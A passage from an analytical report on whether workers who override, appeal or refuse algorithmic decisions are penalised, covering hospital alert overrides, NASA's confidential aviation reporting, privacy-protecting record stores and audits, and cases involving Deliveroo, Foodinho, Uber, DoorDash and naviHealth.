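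Citron and Pasquale address the related worry that people will game a scoring system once they know its rules. They concede that some signals would lose value, but argue that the ones used in credit evaluation are hard to fake. A borrower cannot easily invent years of repayments, for example. Their argument does not apply to appeals, because a script can file thousands of them with almost no effort.

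A second objection is that the duty of care may require a worker to follow the system. According to Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, adding human review even to a simple algorithmic tool tends to produce more mistakes. Suppose a hospital's tool is right in 95 of 100 cases, and staff override it ten times, correcting three errors but replacing seven correct decisions with wrong ones. Four more patients then receive the wrong treatment than if staff had always followed the tool.

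The unions do not say that nurses should distrust every tool. In National Nurses United's *Nurses applaud passage of critical A.I. bills out of committee*, Reding says health workers "are not against technology that supplements our practice". A nurse who ignores a reliable alarm out of irritation can be as negligent as one who ignores a patient's pulse. A defensible right to override therefore needs limits on when a professional may use it. The California Assembly's *AB 2575* (2026) summarises the bill's April 2026 text, which refers to the worker's scope of practice and the applicable standard of care.

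### Proving misconduct by other means

Defenders of the rule answer that an employer can prove misconduct without relying on the act of contesting. Suppose a doctor overrides an allergy warning and prescribes penicillin to a patient whose chart records a severe reaction to it. The hospital can discipline the doctor for ignoring the chart, and would have the same case without the software. Ortega argues in Capitol Weekly that clinicians must still follow the standard of care, and that employers could still discipline them for reasons other than the override.

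The answer also works for many kinds of fraud. A hospital can look for drug theft by tracing missing doses, as Knight and colleagues did. When a customer says a parcel never arrived, a shop can check the delivery photograph or ask the courier.

This view works less well when the appeals are themselves the abuse, as when a seller uses a script to flood a platform with them. The platform could limit every account to, say, five open appeals, whatever the owner's history. But an honest seller with 30 wrongly removed listings would then have to wait, so letting only automated floods count against a person may do less harm than limiting everyone.

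The rule also makes it harder to decide which cases to check, because an employer could not single out people who override. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 decisions on file, including 100 overrides. Reviewing every override would mean opening 100 charts. A random sample of 200 charts would contain only about ten overrides, so the hospital would do twice the work and probably miss most of the careless ones. But the sample would also include about 190 cases in which staff accepted the system's advice, so it could expose people who accept bad advice without thinking. A review of overrides alone would miss them. Random checks may be too slow to catch rare and dangerous conduct, such as stealing opioids.

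Finally, other misconduct can serve as a pretext for punishment. A manager who resents a nurse's overrides might discipline her for late paperwork, even though half the ward's staff also submit theirs late. The nurse may have to show that colleagues with equally late paperwork went unpunished, but the hospital holds the records she would need.

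## The view that records should be kept but not used against individuals

On this view, organisations should keep records of overrides, appeals and refusals and study them for faults in the system, but never use them against the people who contested the decisions. A nurse who thinks her manager punished her for overriding software, with late paperwork as the excuse, needs the override log to make her case. If the hospital had deleted the log to protect her, it would have destroyed her evidence and lost a list of the occasions when a trained person thought the software was wrong.

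Without such records, auditors have to read many more files to find a system's mistakes. Suppose welfare software decides 10,000 claims and gets 300 wrong. An auditor who opens files at random will read about 33 for every mistake. If claimants appeal 500 decisions and 150 of those decisions are wrong, an auditor who reads the appeals will find a mistake in three files out of ten. The auditor still needs some random checks, though far fewer, because appeals are not a representative sample. Few people appeal when they receive money they should not have, and many never complain.

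### Aviation's reporting system

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company, but according to NASA (2021) there was no way to share the warning with other airlines. In April 1976, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to share such warnings.

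The FAA helps to fund the system, but because it enforces the rules of American aviation, the reports go to NASA, which has no power to fine a pilot or suspend a licence. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes this arrangement as a buffer between those who report lapses and those who police aviation. Under its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA will not seek the reports, and NASA will not release anything that might reveal who was involved.

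NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains how staff handle a report:

1. It arrives with an identification strip, which carries the reporter's name and address.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid, NASA can send an alert without names to an organisation able to fix it.
3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up details.
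4. NASA returns the strip, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy.
5. Analysts remove all other identifying details, merge reports of the same event and add selected records to a public database. NASA then destroys the originals.

The FAA can still learn of a violation from another source and act on it. The returned strip then becomes valuable, because it proves that the pilot reported the incident. The FAA may still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if she meets four conditions:

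- the violation was inadvertent, not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence;
- no FAA enforcement action has found her in violation during the previous five years;
- she sent NASA the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

Confidentiality also has exceptions. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, without removing the names.

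By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts. The number of reports had grown from about 400 a month in the early days to 8,841 a month. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather. The growth in reports suggests that people trust the system, although nobody can count the accidents it has prevented.

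An employer could not copy the immunity rules word for word. An override is deliberate, so the first condition would leave every nurse unprotected. A usable version would have to protect honest professional judgement instead. A pilot also chooses to write to NASA, whereas hospital software logs an override automatically, so the employer has the record from the start. But the five-year condition carries over well. Only violations that the FAA has established count, so a pilot can file fifty reports without losing protection.

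### Repairing alerts with override records

Hospitals offer the best evidence that override records can help repair a system. Prescribing software interrupts doctors when an order looks risky, and they dismiss most of the warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which staff overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. In many of the studies, clinicians checked patients' charts to judge whether the overrides were appropriate. The share they judged appropriate varied greatly, even for the same type of alert.

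| Subject of the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Risk to older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

These ranges are so wide that a doctor's override count means little until someone looks at the alerts. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns managers against equating overrides with inattention or unsafe care, and against relying on a single override rate.

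The most detailed repair project began when a student researcher at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, happened to notice angry remarks in the box where staff explain their overrides. The remarks were collected for audits and did not normally reach the people who maintained the alerts. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then checked samples of them against patients' charts and the software's logic, and reported the results in *Cranky comments*. Of the 282 rules that had triggered an alert in nearly two years, 120 had at least ten comments. The researchers classed 62 of these as broken and found that another 13 overlooked important information in the chart. Together these made up 27% of all active rules. The researchers classed a rule as broken if even one alert contradicted its logic, so many of these rules may have worked most of the time.

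One of the broken rules warned doctors about low potassium in patients taking digoxin, a heart drug. It also fired when the laboratory entered a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed" for a damaged blood sample. After the hospital corrected the rule, weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474. Another rule recommended a beta blocker for patients already taking one, because the software filed carvedilol under a different drug class. A manager who saw only the totals would have concluded that doctors were ignoring heart warnings.

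The wording of staff comments was more useful than their number for finding faulty rules. Ranking the rules by how often they attracted comments did worse than putting them in random order. When the researchers ranked them by the share of comments with frustrated words or punctuation, 16 of the top 20 had a fault, against about 12 expected by chance. One doctor had written "you are stupid" to the software. Staff who expected a manager to read their comments would probably write something blander, and the hospital would lose its best sign of which rules were faulty.

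*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Nurses took no action on 98% of the alerts about suicidal patients, and Mayo's expert panel blamed the alert's design. The alert relied on diagnoses such as depression in a patient's general list of problems, not on the reason for admission, and it offered the nurse no way to act on it. In a personnel file, the same overrides would look like serious neglect.

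Overrides of another Mayo alert, about isolating infectious patients, rose sharply around the time the clinic ended universal masking. The alert interrupted bedside nurses, but it was infection-control staff who needed the information. The team recommended sending it silently to infection control, but published no before-and-after figures. To find the cause, the team needed users' roles, hospitals and departments, but not nurses' names.

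Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee collected 85,886 override comments in a year, too many for its alert team to read closely. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, a language model, summarise the comments on eight alerts. Five experts rated its summaries as more complete than those of two physicians. A summary can convey a complaint without identifying who made it, although Vanderbilt's version quoted sample comments word for word. An earlier review programme at Vanderbilt had cut unnecessary alerts by 15%. *Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems* reports a 40% cut in interruptions about drug interactions at a children's hospital, and *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre that reduced its alerts by 75% after finding 92% of them clinically insignificant. These reductions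 in interruptions do not necessarily mean that patients were healthier.

A hospital can also withdraw bad alerts without any personal records. For *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) anonymously surveyed doctors and dentists at Gunma University Hospital in Japan. The hospital then removed two unpopular alerts, which spared its staff about 13,000 interruptions a month. One alert had flagged prescriptions for "powerful drugs", which did not increase after the change. The other had flagged prescriptions with seven or more drugs. Their share rose by about half a percentage point, and the researchers observed no resulting harm to patients. But only a quarter of the staff replied, and a survey misses faults that nobody remembers, which a log would include.

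But not every logged override is evidence of bad software. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, one of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, found that only 29% of 289 sampled overrides of kidney alerts were appropriate, and that the most frequent overriders did slightly worse than their colleagues. A hospital that promises not to punish overrides still needs a way to deal with dangerous prescribing.

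### A separate store for contest records

An organisation that wanted to apply these lessons could keep two copies of each contest record. The working copy would stay with the case, because a patient's chart must show that a nurse withheld a drug, and an appeals team must know which appeals are open. The other would go into a separate store for people who study the system's faults. It would contain the software version, its output, the person's decision and reason, and the result of any review, with a code in place of the person's name.

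A common way to make the code is to run each staff number through a hash function, a formula that turns it into a scrambled string. If the formula is public, a manager can run all 10,000 staff numbers through it in under a second and see which results match the codes in the records. A keyed hash prevents this, because the formula also requires a secret key. Someone outside the chain of command, such as an ombudsman, could hold that key.

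Access would then depend on a person's job:

| Role | Access |
|---|---|
| Engineers who repair the system | Coded records and reasons, without names |
| Managers, personnel staff and fraud teams | Totals for large groups only |
| Auditors | Coded records linked to later penalties |
| Key holder | Names and codes, but not the details of cases |
| The person who contested | Their own record |

The store should also log every search, so that an auditor can see whether a fraud team has been looking up appellants. Access controls cannot stop a ward manager from opening a patient's chart and noticing an override, so the organisation also needs a rule against citing overrides in appraisals and disciplinary cases. It could also give each person a dated receipt, like the strip NASA returns to people who file aviation safety reports. A nurse would then have proof that she overrode the software, even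 after the hospital had deleted the link between the record and her name.

### Keeping contest records out of scores

Deleting a field called "number of appeals" from a scoring model is easy, but engineers also have to find every field that depends on it, such as "days since last dispute" or "contacts with support". Then they can test for proxies by training a second model to predict, from the remaining inputs, who has contested a decision. Given one random person who has contested a decision and one who hasn't, a model with no useful information will pick the contester 50% of the time. If the second model is right 80% of the time, the remaining inputs still reveal a lot about who has contested. The engineers can remove these inputs one by one to see which contribute most to the predictions.

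Some proxies can be corrected. If a courier accepts 30 of 40 jobs because the other ten came during a strike, the store could send the dispatch program a corrected count of 30 out of 30 without giving the reason. For refusals on safety grounds, somebody would have to check at least a sample of the reasons, since couriers could otherwise call every badly paid job dangerous.

People could still be penalized for misconduct if other evidence, such as a patient's chart, proved it. A reviewer can test a penalty by asking whether the file would still justify it with every override, appeal and refusal removed. A seller who supports an appeal with a forged invoice could be penalized for the forgery, but not for appealing. A seller who had only lost nine appeals could not be penalized, because removing them would leave nothing in her file.

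The people who study the store will sometimes find a real danger, such as a doctor who repeatedly overrides sound kidney warnings. They could send the doctor's code to the key holder, who would ask a clinical reviewer to examine the doctor's charts. This resembles NASA's exception for crimes and accidents, and it needs equally specific limits. If engineers could refer anyone whose overrides seemed "concerning", the exception would bring back the penalty the store was meant to prevent.

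### Correcting a flag everywhere it went

Winning an appeal often reverses only the decision under appeal. Suppose a marketplace wrongly flags a seller for counterfeit goods and removes her listing. The flag raises her risk score, the payments team starts withholding her money, and an advertising partner suspends her account. Engineers also add the case to the next model's training data as an example of fraud. She wins her appeal and the marketplace restores her listing, but the other four consequences continue.

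To prevent this, the marketplace could number every flag and keep a list of the systems and companies that receive it. After a successful appeal, the marketplace would send a correction to everyone on the list. Each recipient would have to confirm that it had deleted the flag, recalculated any score and reopened any decision that relied on it. Engineers would also relabel the training example. Article 19 of the GDPR already imposes part of this duty by requiring organisations to tell recipients about corrections to personal data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

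The correction should remove the flag without adding a note that the seller was "cleared on appeal", because that note would be a new record that she contested a decision. She also should not gain points for winning, because a bonus for successful appeals would put people who never needed to appeal at a disadvantage.

### Time limits and small groups

The sooner the key holder destroys the key, the less chance anyone has to misuse it, but an auditor needs the key to find out what happened to people after they contested. A workable schedule might keep it for two years, which allows a year of follow-up and time for the analysis. After that, the coded records, with dates rounded to the month, could be kept until the organisation retires that version of the software. Patients' charts and other working copies would follow their own legal schedules.

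Published totals need a minimum group size, perhaps ten people, but readers can sometimes work out a withheld figure by subtraction. Suppose a hospital reports 46 overrides on four wards, with 20, 14 and 9 on the three large wards, and withholds the figure for the fourth, which has four nurses. Readers can work out that those nurses made three overrides. To prevent this, the hospital would have to withhold a second ward's figure as well, or publish a combined figure for the two wards.

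Even a larger group's total can expose one person. If a ward has 12 nurses and one of them makes 90% of the overrides, her colleagues will know that the total is mostly hers. A second rule could withhold any total if one person contributed more than, say, half of it. Free text needs separate treatment, since a phrase such as "as I told Dr Patel on Tuesday" identifies the writer without a name. Analysts can instead pass on the reason in their own words.

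### An audit for hidden penalties

An organisation can follow these rules and still unknowingly penalise people who contest automated decisions. The stored records can be used to check for this, as an example with invented figures shows.

A platform pairs each of 5,000 people who contested a decision and won with a person who never contested one but has a similar account age, country, volume of business and record of proven violations. An auditor follows both members of each pair for a year from the same date and counts adverse actions, such as suspensions, lower limits and extra checks. Of those who contested, 300 (6%) face at least one adverse action, compared with 200 (4%) of those who did not.

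The gap is 2 percentage points. If the auditor treats the groups as independent samples, its standard error is:

√(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 5,000 + 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 5,000) ≈ 0.0044

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 0.85 points and a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 2.9 points. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The auditor studies only people who won because the original accusation against them was wrong, so that accusation cannot explain their later trouble.

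Matching can still miss important differences. A photographer of artistic nudes may face repeated wrongful removals, whether or not they appeal, because the same faulty software keeps judging the pictures. A better comparison group might be people whom the platform wrongly flagged and then cleared through its own random checks, without an appeal. Contesters may also differ in ways that nobody recorded, for example by selling riskier goods. Other differences could hide a penalty, because people who win appeals may be unusually careful about the rules, and those who leave in disgust can no longer be suspended.

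Rescoring the same people tests the cause more directly. Suppose the software alone triggered 240 of the 300 adverse actions. The auditor loads the version that was running at the time, replaces each person's contest history with that of someone who never contested, and leaves everything else unchanged. Only 170 of the 240 now cross the threshold, so the record made the difference for the other 70. Those 70 people account for 1.4 of the 2 points if staff would not have acted against them anyway. Proxies, human decisions or poor matching could explain the remaining 0.6.

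Leaving the contest fields blank in the test could mislead the auditor, because some models treat missing data as a warning sign. The auditor must also recalculate any field derived from the contest history. Even then, a model trained on contest records may have learned to give related inputs more or less weight, so the auditor should repeat the test with a model retrained without those records.

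The audit needs another adjustment for scores that rank people against each other. Bluesight scales its drug-theft scores so that the top 1% of users are red. Removing overrides from everyone's scores would leave the number of red scores about the same, so the auditor would have to check whether different people had become red.

Rescoring also cannot show whether reading someone's file affects a manager's decision. To test that, the organisation could ask reviewers to judge cases that are identical except that some, chosen at random, include a history of appeals. If reviewers choose harsher outcomes when they see the history, the organisation should hide it from them.

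### Proxies, small teams and new uses

Critics can object that proxies will remain however carefully engineers search for them. Many are useful for other reasons. A nurse who questions software may take longer over each patient, for example, and a hospital has good reasons to measure time. Deleting every input related to contesting could leave almost nothing to base a score on. The audit partly answers this objection by measuring the penalty that remains, so the organisation can decide whether an input is useful enough to justify it. But the audit does not show whether a particular nurse's score suffered.

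Access rules offer less protection in small teams. In a clinic with three nurses, everyone already knows who argues with the software. The audit also fails when numbers are small. With 200 people in each group instead of 5,000, the same rates of 6% and 4% would give an interval from about −2.3 to 6.3 points, which is compatible with a large penalty or none. Small organisations could pool their records, as ASRS pools reports from pilots at different airlines. An independent body with no power over the staff, like NASA, would be a safer host than the software vendor, which may also sell scores that rate the same staff.

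The third objection is that people find new uses for useful data. A manager may promise that nobody will use the records for discipline, but a successor may want to use them to find "difficult" staff before a round of redundancies. A court can also order a hospital to hand over records, regardless of the hospital's own policy. Even in aviation, which has a long tradition of confidential reporting, the FAA has needed to add legal protection. In October 2026 it finalised an order that generally exempts safety information volunteered to the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, a government and industry partnership, from public-records requests. According to *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026), the agency said that participants might hold back sensitive information if it could later become public. The order excludes possible crimes, intentional falsification, reckless conduct and substance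 abuse, among other misconduct.

That order restricts disclosure to the public, but a nurse is more likely to worry about her employer. A law could restrict the employer's use of the records, and Senator Markey's Right to Override Act includes a clause on "override data". Destroying the key protects staff better than any promise, because nobody can obtain a list of names that no longer exists. NASA can return a pilot's strip soon after its analysts finish with the report. An employer that wants to audit its own treatment of staff has to keep the key much longer, and during that time its staff must rely on the rules for protection.

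## Are workers penalised for refusing or overriding?

Platforms and employers have penalised workers for refusing jobs and for departing from an algorithm's prediction. The strongest evidence comes from Italy, where judges and the data protection authority examined how delivery companies ranked their riders. There is less evidence about employees who override software, and most of it comes from journalists, unions and the workers themselves.

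### Deliveroo's booking scores

Until November 2020, the food delivery platform Deliveroo let riders in Italy book shifts in advance, in an order based on their scores. Riders with the highest scores could book from 11 a.m. and choose any shift. Those with lower scores had to wait until 3 p.m. or 5 p.m. and choose from what was left.

*Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm* (Purificato, 2021) explains that Deliveroo scored riders on reliability and participation. Reliability fell when a rider booked a shift and did not log in within its first 15 minutes. Participation depended on how often the rider was available from 8 p.m. to 10 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays, when most people order food. A missed shift stayed in the statistics for 14 working days. Riders could cancel without losing points only if they did so at least 24 hours before the shift.

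Three local unions sued in December 2019. They argued that the algorithm did not account for a rider's reasons, so someone who joined a strike, fell ill or had to look after a child lost as many points as someone who overslept. On 31 December 2020 the Bologna court agreed and ruled that the system was indirectly discriminatory, meaning that an apparently neutral rule put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The court treated union activity as a form of belief, which Italian equality law protects.

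Deliveroo answered that riders could cancel until the moment a shift began, or log in 14 minutes and 59 seconds late, without affecting their statistics. The judge found that the company's contract and website contradicted this. Deliveroo also argued that a striking rider could log in and make no deliveries. But riders had to travel to the area they had booked before they could log in, and the judge considered that having to turn up for work was incompatible with a strike. Deliveroo made no exception for strikes, although one witness said it could prevent a rider's score from falling after a system fault, or after an accident when the rider had booked consecutive shifts.

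The court ordered Deliveroo to publish the decision and pay the unions €50,000 in damages. Some news reports, including Startbase's *Court ruling against Deliveroo* (2021), wrongly said the sum was for each rider. Deliveroo replied that it had already replaced the system and that the discrimination was only theoretical. Its Italian general manager, quoted in DP Tribune's *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' Deliveroo rider ranking algorithm*, said the company disagreed with the decision.

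The word "theoretical" is partly justified. The unions did not have to name a rider who had lost shifts after a strike, because Italian law lets them sue on behalf of people they cannot identify. Once they had presented facts that suggested discrimination, Deliveroo had to disprove it, and the company offered no evidence of how its algorithm worked. The decision is therefore good evidence that the rule could penalise strikers, but it does not show how many lost work.

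### Refused orders at Foodinho

Foodinho, the Italian company of the delivery group Glovo, also gave riders with high scores the first choice of shifts. Hodge's *Italian DPA cites biased tech in $3.1M GDPR fine* reports that the scoring formula could penalise riders according to how many jobs they accepted or rejected. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021. The Garante's *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l* lists failures to explain the scoring to riders and to give them a way to obtain human intervention or contest the results. In a separate case, the Garante fined Deliveroo €2.5 million over its algorithms for assigning orders and booking shifts, according to JD Supra.

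The authority opened a second investigation of Foodinho after Sebastian Galassi, a rider in Florence, died following a road accident during a delivery in October 2022. The company's system then sent Galassi an automatic message about the deactivation of the account. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) sets out how the company calculated its "excellence score" from a rider's last 28 days of work. In Florence the weights were:

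- 45% for the number of orders delivered;
- 33% for customers' ratings;
- 17% for time worked during the busiest hours, usually Saturday and Sunday evenings;
- 5% for booked shifts that the rider missed.

The company scaled each part of the score from 0 to 5 relative to other riders in the same city. If the lowest rider had a 4 and the highest a 5, a rider with 4.5 would get 2.5, so small differences between riders could become large ones. None of the four parts counts refusals, but a rider who refuses orders will usually deliver fewer. Each point lost on deliveries took 0.45 points off the total, nine times as much as a point lost on missed shifts.

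Foodinho told the authority that refusing work had no direct consequences. It said it never deactivated riders' accounts or excluded riders from a time slot for declining orders. It also said that "reassigning" an order, its term for refusing an order or cancelling it after accepting, did not affect a rider's score or chance of getting other orders.

Its own files contradicted this. Foodinho had commissioned an expert report to show that people, rather than software, decided on deactivations. In the data behind that report, the authority found disconnections for which staff had entered "REASSIGNMENTS" as the reason. (The expert had also searched only for records containing a staff member's e-mail address, so the search could not have found any deactivation by software alone.)

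Slides for training staff described a milder penalty. According to the slides, if a rider reassigned even one order in a slot, the collective agreement allowed the company to remove the rider's guaranteed booking for the adjacent slots. For the time being, the company removed the guarantee only when a rider reassigned every order in a slot, though this could vary by city. Foodinho warned riders on its website that reassigning orders often could reduce their earnings and slow the growth of their score, because the algorithm might need time to find them another order.

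Foodinho defended the loss of guaranteed bookings as a way to protect customers and keep the service running, and denied that this loss reduced riders' opportunities to work. It also said it did not use "many reassignments" as a ground for blocking or deactivating accounts in Italy, although its software included the option. It had removed the option by the end of February 2024.

The authority rejected these answers. Italian law forbids platforms from excluding delivery riders, or reducing their opportunities to work, because they did not accept a job, and the authority found that Foodinho had done both. It fined the company €5 million for this and many other violations, according to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024).

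Foodinho's disconnection of riders who reassigned orders is the best-documented penalty for refusal, because the evidence came from the company's records and contradicted what it had told the investigators. Foodinho never disclosed how many reassignments led to disconnection. Some reassignments are also dishonest, and the company had a separate category for riders who collected an order and then reassigned it to keep the food.

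In November 2023 the labour court in Palermo declared three of the score's four parts discriminatory: the number of deliveries, the busy hours and the missed shifts. It ordered Foodinho to draw up a plan to remove their effects.

Foodinho's riders also found it hard to contest what the company recorded about them. They could object to their customer ratings only in general terms, because the app did not show which order a rating belonged to. If the company suspected a rider of fraud, it gave the rider six days to reply and suspended their account while it waited, so they could not work.

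### Fraud scores at Ola and Uber

Platforms may also count refusals or disputes in scores that workers never see. Drivers for Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, went to court in the Netherlands to find out what the companies did with their data. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely ruled in their favour.

Ola gave drivers a "fraud probability score" and an earnings profile. The court ordered it to disclose meaningful information about how it used both in automated decisions, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. WageIndicator's *April 2023* describes how Uber closed some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without personal contact. Uber argued that it had to protect trade secrets, but the court held that this did not justify withholding information drivers needed to understand the decisions. In October 2023 Uber had still not fully complied. Eurofound's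 *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

The drivers' cases against Ola were about access to information. They establish that Ola's fraud score existed and that drivers had a right to an explanation, but not that refusing or complaining made a driver's score worse. A fraud score would penalise contesting if, for example, it rose whenever a driver cancelled a ride or disputed a pay deduction, but Ola's may not have worked this way.

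Uber's pricing system makes a new decision for each ride, and each may change a driver's pay only slightly. The court considered them together, as "successive decisions, each with financial consequences". This reasoning applies more widely. A dispatch program that sends a driver slightly worse offers after each refusal could have a similar effect, and the driver might never notice a single decision worth appealing.

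### Acceptance rates in the United States

American platforms describe some of their rewards for accepting jobs quite openly. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) examines seven of them and draws on interviews with 95 workers. DoorDash, the largest American food delivery platform, records each order that a courier declines. In a programme it was testing in several places, couriers with "Platinum" status had first call on the highest-paying deliveries. To qualify they needed to:

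- accept at least 70% of the orders offered to them;
- complete 95% of the orders they accepted;
- keep a customer rating of 4.7 out of 5;
- make 100 deliveries in 30 days.

Suppose a DoorDash courier has accepted 75 out of 100 offers and then declines ten in a row because a storm has made the roads dangerous. The courier's acceptance rate falls from 75% to 68%, and the courier loses Platinum status. This loss is a penalty in practice, although DoorDash might call the status a reward because couriers without it can still work. The number of well-paid orders on a given evening is limited, and each one that goes to a Platinum courier is unavailable to others, so the courier who stayed off the roads will see worse offers than before.

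DoorDash has a reasonable interest in fast delivery, but the acceptance rate is a poor measure of reliability because it also falls when a courier turns down offers that lose money or is already carrying an order for another app. The completion rate would be a better measure because it shows whether couriers deliver the orders they accept.

DoorDash also lets couriers decline only one offer an hour if they choose to be paid by the hour for the time they spend on deliveries.

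According to its privacy notice, Uber matches drivers with passengers partly by how likely the driver is to accept, based on past behaviour. This could help or hurt a driver who refuses a lot. If she tends to refuse long trips to the airport, the software may send her more of the short ones she prefers. If past behaviour suggests that her neighbour will accept $8 for a trip she would do only for $12, the software may offer it to the neighbour for $8. Researchers at Columbia University have warned that platforms could work out the lowest pay each person will take in this way. The driver who suffers would then be the one who has never refused a bad offer. Uber declined to give Human Rights Watch a full list of the factors it uses to set pay, so outsiders cannot tell which of these outcomes is more common.

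Bonuses can make refusing orders expensive even when the platform never looks at the acceptance rate. DoorDash offered Mae D., a courier in Oregon, $600 for making 250 deliveries in her first two months. She took orders she knew were bad because she could not reach the target if she was "picky". One paid $10 for a round trip of 60 miles. At the US tax authority's 2021 rate of 56 cents a mile, the trip cost her $33.60, so she lost $23.60 and was not paid for her time. Human Rights Watch calculated from her records that, after car expenses, she earned $14.04 an hour with the bonus and $8.50 without it, where the local minimum wage was $14.

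Some platforms record hesitation as well as refusal. *Algorithms of Exploitation*, a Human Rights Watch report on taxi and delivery workers in countries including India, Kenya, Mexico and Britain, notes that companies track how quickly people accept requests. A driver who stops to check whether a trip is worth taking could therefore look worse than one who accepts without reading the offer.

Human Rights Watch campaigns for stricter regulation of these companies, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to talk to it. This matters little for the thresholds, which the platforms published themselves, but it means the interviews cannot be used to determine how much a lower acceptance rate harms a typical worker.

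### Closed accounts and the cost of appealing

In 2023 Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas, and 40 of them said a platform had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those 40 said the company later found they had done nothing wrong. A third had received no explanation, and more than a third could not work out how to appeal. The sample was not random, and Human Rights Watch warns that the results do not apply to other workers. The results also depend on what people remembered and chose to report.

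Human Rights Watch interviewed workers including Sandra C., who delivered groceries for Shipt in Austin. In November 2020 Shipt told her that more than 10% of her deliveries were late and that she had to take an online course. Screenshots showed that she had been late once in over 60 deliveries, or less than 2% of the time. She had good grounds for an appeal but took the course instead because it seemed easier. Five days later Shipt deactivated her for not having taken it. She had to repeat the course twice before the company let her back, and she estimated that she lost hundreds of dollars.

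Sandra C. took the course, which left Shipt's mistake uncorrected. Anyone reading her file would see that she had been told she was often late and had apparently accepted it.

Workers can lose income even when their appeals succeed. Lucy M. sent photographs and location data to Favor, a Texan delivery company, to prove that she had made a delivery it said was missing. Favor restored her account after a week, but the work was her only source of income and she fell behind on her rent. Amazon, whose delivery programme Flex was among the seven platforms, told Human Rights Watch that it does not use automated technology to terminate couriers and that a human is always involved.

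In Washington State, drivers can recover earnings they lost through a wrongful deactivation. Rao, Dalal and colleagues worked with the state's largest union of rideshare drivers to build FareShare, a tool that estimates those losses from a driver's earlier pay. In their 2025 study, they report that the tool had 178 registrations in three months and cut the time needed for each calculation by more than 95%. Neither this study nor the Texas survey followed drivers after they got their accounts back, so neither shows whether platforms treat people worse after a successful appeal.

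### naviHealth's target for case managers

The clearest reported case of a penalty for not following software's advice concerns naviHealth, owned by the American insurer UnitedHealth. Its program nH Predict estimates how long an older patient will need in a nursing home after leaving hospital. It compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of 6 million earlier patients, as Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the news site STAT explain in an article reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*.

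According to internal documents that STAT obtained, naviHealth told its case managers in 2022 to keep patients' stays within 3% of the program's prediction. In 2023 it narrowed the target to 1%. Ars Technica, summarising STAT's findings, reports that case managers who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

A tolerance of 1% leaves almost no room for judgement. In 2019, the program predicted a stay of 16.6 days for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder. One per cent of that is four hours, and 3% is half a day. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still could not dress herself or go to the bathroom alone. A federal judge later ruled that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

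STAT's summary of its work, in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, calls the 1% an overall target. If naviHealth applied it to a case manager's average, one long stay would not necessarily make the manager miss it. For 20 patients with predicted stays of 17 days each, or 340 days in total, the tolerance would be 3.4 days. If one patient needed five extra days, the manager would miss the target unless others went home early. Giving one patient more time would then put pressure on the care of the rest.

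One former case manager, Amber Lynch, told STAT that naviHealth fired her for missing the target and for falling behind with her paperwork. Her account therefore does not show that missing the target alone would have led to her dismissal. The documents are better evidence because they set out a rule for all case managers.

The company has consistently described the program as a guide. It told STAT in a statement that naviHealth does not use the tool "to make coverage determinations" and bases those on Medicare's criteria and the patient's insurance plan. The statement does not address the target, and even if it is true of the formal decisions, case managers could still have a strong reason to follow the prediction.

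### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. Their *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company disciplines and dismisses employees who deviate from the program's projections. They cite STAT's reporting elsewhere in it, so the complaint should not count as a second, independent source.

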